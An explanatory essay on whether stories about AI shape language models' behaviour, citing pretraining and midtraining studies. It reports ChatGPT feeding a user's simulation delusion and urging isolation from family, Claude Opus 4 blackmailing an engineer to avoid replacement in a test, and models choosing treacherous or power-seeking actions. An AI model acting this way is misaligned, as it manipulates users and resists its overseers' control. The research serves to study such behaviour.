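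*The "Truman Show" Delusion* (Gold and Gold, 2012) described patients who believed that someone was filming them and broadcasting their lives to entertain other people. There were five such patients (McGill University, *Why some people think they're trapped in a real-life "Truman Show"*, 2012). One of them, Mr D., worked on a reality show. He became convinced that he was its secret contestant and that a film crew paid by his family was controlling his thoughts (Mind Hacks, *A delusional life on film*, 2012).

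Clinicians generally distinguish what a delusion is about from what causes it. The content comes from the person's culture, so the same illness can produce different beliefs in different decades. In 1919 the Viennese psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who thought a distant machine was controlling their thoughts and showing them pictures. They tended to imagine it as a magic lantern or a cinema projector. Mr D.'s belief about his thoughts is very similar, with a television crew in place of the projector. He had also been sleeping little, talking fast and feeling irritable for two weeks before he went into hospital. Those are common signs of mania, and seeing a film about television doesn't explain them.

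The Golds still left room for culture to matter. In an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Truman Show delusion* (2012), one of them said that North American researchers overlook the part that surroundings play in psychosis. He wondered what reality television, street cameras and YouTube might do to people "otherwise predisposed to grandiosity and paranoia". A film or a technology might push such a person into an illness they would otherwise have avoided or developed later. Five patients are too few to show this. Researchers would need evidence that more people are falling ill, not just that more ill people are talking about television.

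### A chatbot that played along

In June 2025 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan. According to The Star's reprint of her article, *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), he had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he started asking it about the theory that the world is a simulation.

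ChatGPT told him that the world hadn't been built for him: "It was built to contain you. But it failed. You're waking up" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* (2025) reports that it also called him one of the "Breakers", whose job was to wake false systems from within, and encouraged him to pull away from friends and family. When he eventually challenged it, ChatGPT told him it had lied and manipulated him. That confession is poor evidence of why ChatGPT had said any of this, because it was generated in the same way as the rest of the story.

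In these conversations, ChatGPT played Morpheus from *The Matrix* rather than the machines. Unlike a film, it could also fit the plot to Torres's own life and continue for as long as he kept typing.

The Times reported that Torres had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality, and that he believed ChatGPT had distorted his sense of reality and nearly killed him. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected to this framing. He accepted that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions, but saw no evidence that it had caused them. Gruber has a point, since Torres raised the subject himself, and many people who become psychotic have no earlier history of it. But a friend who hears someone say the world is fake will usually argue, or at least worry, and feeding the delusion instead can do a lot of harm even if something else started it.

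WBUR (2025) reported that journalists and experts were hearing from people besides Torres whom chatbots had convinced that their world wasn't real. These people came forward, so their cases don't show how common the problem is among hundreds of millions of users.

The usual explanation for ChatGPT's behaviour is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them, which training can encourage because people like being agreed with. A commenter on a blog post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, suspected instead that chatbots had learned the behaviour from flattering manipulators in fiction, such as Iago in *Othello*. That is only a guess, but researchers have started to test a similar idea about fictional AIs.

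### Do models copy the AIs they read about?

A language model first learns to predict text from a large part of the internet, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then train it to act as an assistant. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (Turner, 2025) set out the hypothesis that a model trained on thousands of accounts of treacherous AIs will learn to predict that an AI will be treacherous, and will behave that way when told that it is an AI. The paper called for experiments to test this. Research papers warning about deceptive AI could have the same effect as fiction.

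*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study. It compared models that were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed about 9% of the text, including most discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Others were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of documents written for the study, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

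The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one situation, based on a passage from AI 2027, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The specially written documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from a textbook. The last column below gives results after assistant training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

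| What the model read | Chose the bad action: article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

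A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The other results are more convincing. Reading about well-behaved AIs made a large difference, even on questions the documents didn't cover, and so did reading about badly behaved ones just before the test.

One result goes against the simple version of the hypothesis. After assistant training, the model that had been given text about badly behaved AIs throughout did better than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that including text about bad behaviour early may make the behaviour easier to remove in later training. Adding the same kind of documents at the end had the opposite effect, and the researchers don't have a full explanation.

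The study's specially written documents also don't isolate the effect of fiction, because they mixed science fiction passages and film plots with news articles, lectures and research papers. Tice and colleagues did test two sets of fiction alone. One consisted of out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a cheerful companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other consisted of nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with a special name. Neither set improved the models' choices nearly as much as the targeted documents did. The researchers thought this might be because stories devote so much of their text to plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. They didn't run the same comparison with stories about evil AIs.

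### Where the blackmail came from

Anthropic has blamed fiction for its own models' attempts at blackmail. In a 2025 test, its model Claude Opus 4 read emails at an invented company, which showed that another AI was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the model's only real options were to accept being replaced or try blackmail. Opus 4 tried blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and models from other developers sometimes did the same.

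In a longer account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider whether Anthropic's later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They conclude that the training had mostly just failed to cover the situation. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of chats, while the test had the model use tools such as email. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining. In this case, it would have taken the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. They write that the model had "most likely" picked up these expectations from science fiction.

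Anthropic was less cautious on X, where it said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

Kutasov and colleagues have two main pieces of evidence. The first is that, in a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly playing a character. The second comes from training models on new stories in which AIs behave admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. Together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Bad behaviour was also 1.3 to 3 times less common when about 12,000 stories showing good "mental health", such as staying calm in a difficult conversation, were added to the documents than when the documents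 were used without them.

This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that stories caused the problem, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. A forum post, *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, makes this objection ("hyperstition" is a name for ideas that make themselves come true). In the discussion below it, the writer offers two other explanations for the results. The model could have learned blackmail from stories about people, such as an employee about to lose their job, and the affair was an obvious hint that blackmail came next in the plot. Or later training on difficult tasks could have given it a slight drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs might hide the problem.

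Anthropic's other results don't settle the question. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical problem matched the company's best result from training directly on similar dilemmas, and took much less data. Those conversations contain no fictional AIs, good or bad. A commenter on the forum post makes the fair point that this shows how to fix the behaviour but is little evidence of where it came from. The same commenter considers the positive stories useful but not conclusive evidence for Anthropic's explanation. A direct test would be to pretrain a capable model without stories about evil AIs and see whether it still resorts to blackmail. The models Tice and colleagues trained on filtered text were too small to be capable of anything so complicated.

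According to the forum post, the explanation is also convenient for an AI company, because many readers took it to mean that novelists and critics of AI were to blame. But even if the explanation is right, Anthropic chose the training text, which Ellison could hardly have foreseen in 1967.

### How much survives later training?

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, responds to people who say that the group's scenarios could bring about the disasters they describe. The group argues that training after pretraining matters much more, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" of everything a model reads. The group has an interest in this being true, but some later experiments support it.

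Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, worked with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They trained one on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then on examples where following the charter also made the most profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 2% of the examples (164) to favour profit over the charter and repeated the training, and the rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter when asked about it in conversation.

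In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported the results of training a model about the size of o4-mini on the documents that Tice and colleagues had written. Reading about good or bad AIs affected the model's answers to questions like those in the original study. After the model had trained on mathematics and coding, the documents made no consistent difference in more realistic chats and tasks. In a blackmail test, one of the exceptions, the model that had read about good AIs behaved better.

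Anthropic, however, found that the benefits of its documents lasted through later training. That may be because its later training also rewarded good behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. The documents also differed. Together, the results suggest that what a model reads matters most where later training gives it no clear guidance.

Training a model on a concentrated set of stories can change its behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice, including 100 in which the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave such advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and never with polite ones. The rate with rude users was higher when a third of the stories showed this behavior.

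*Story Imprinting* also found that models learn more from characters who resemble them, so a helpful assistant learns more from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. The characters it tested were all human. If fictional AIs work the same way, AM, who helps no one, may be a less dangerous example than the humanoids in "With Folded Hands", who are polite and eager to serve.

That is speculation, because nobody has published a test of captivity stories specifically. Tice and colleagues asked about deception, power and avoiding shutdown. The AI stories Anthropic used were all meant to set a good example. Betley and colleagues' version of GPT-4o said that AIs should enslave humans after it was trained on insecure code, and nobody traced the idea to *The Matrix* or any other story. A proper test would train two models on the same text, except that one model's text would leave out captivity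 stories and discussions of them, and then give both models a goal that would be easier to reach if people couldn't leave. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* tentatively recommends leaving "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" out of pretraining, but offers no evidence that this would make a difference.
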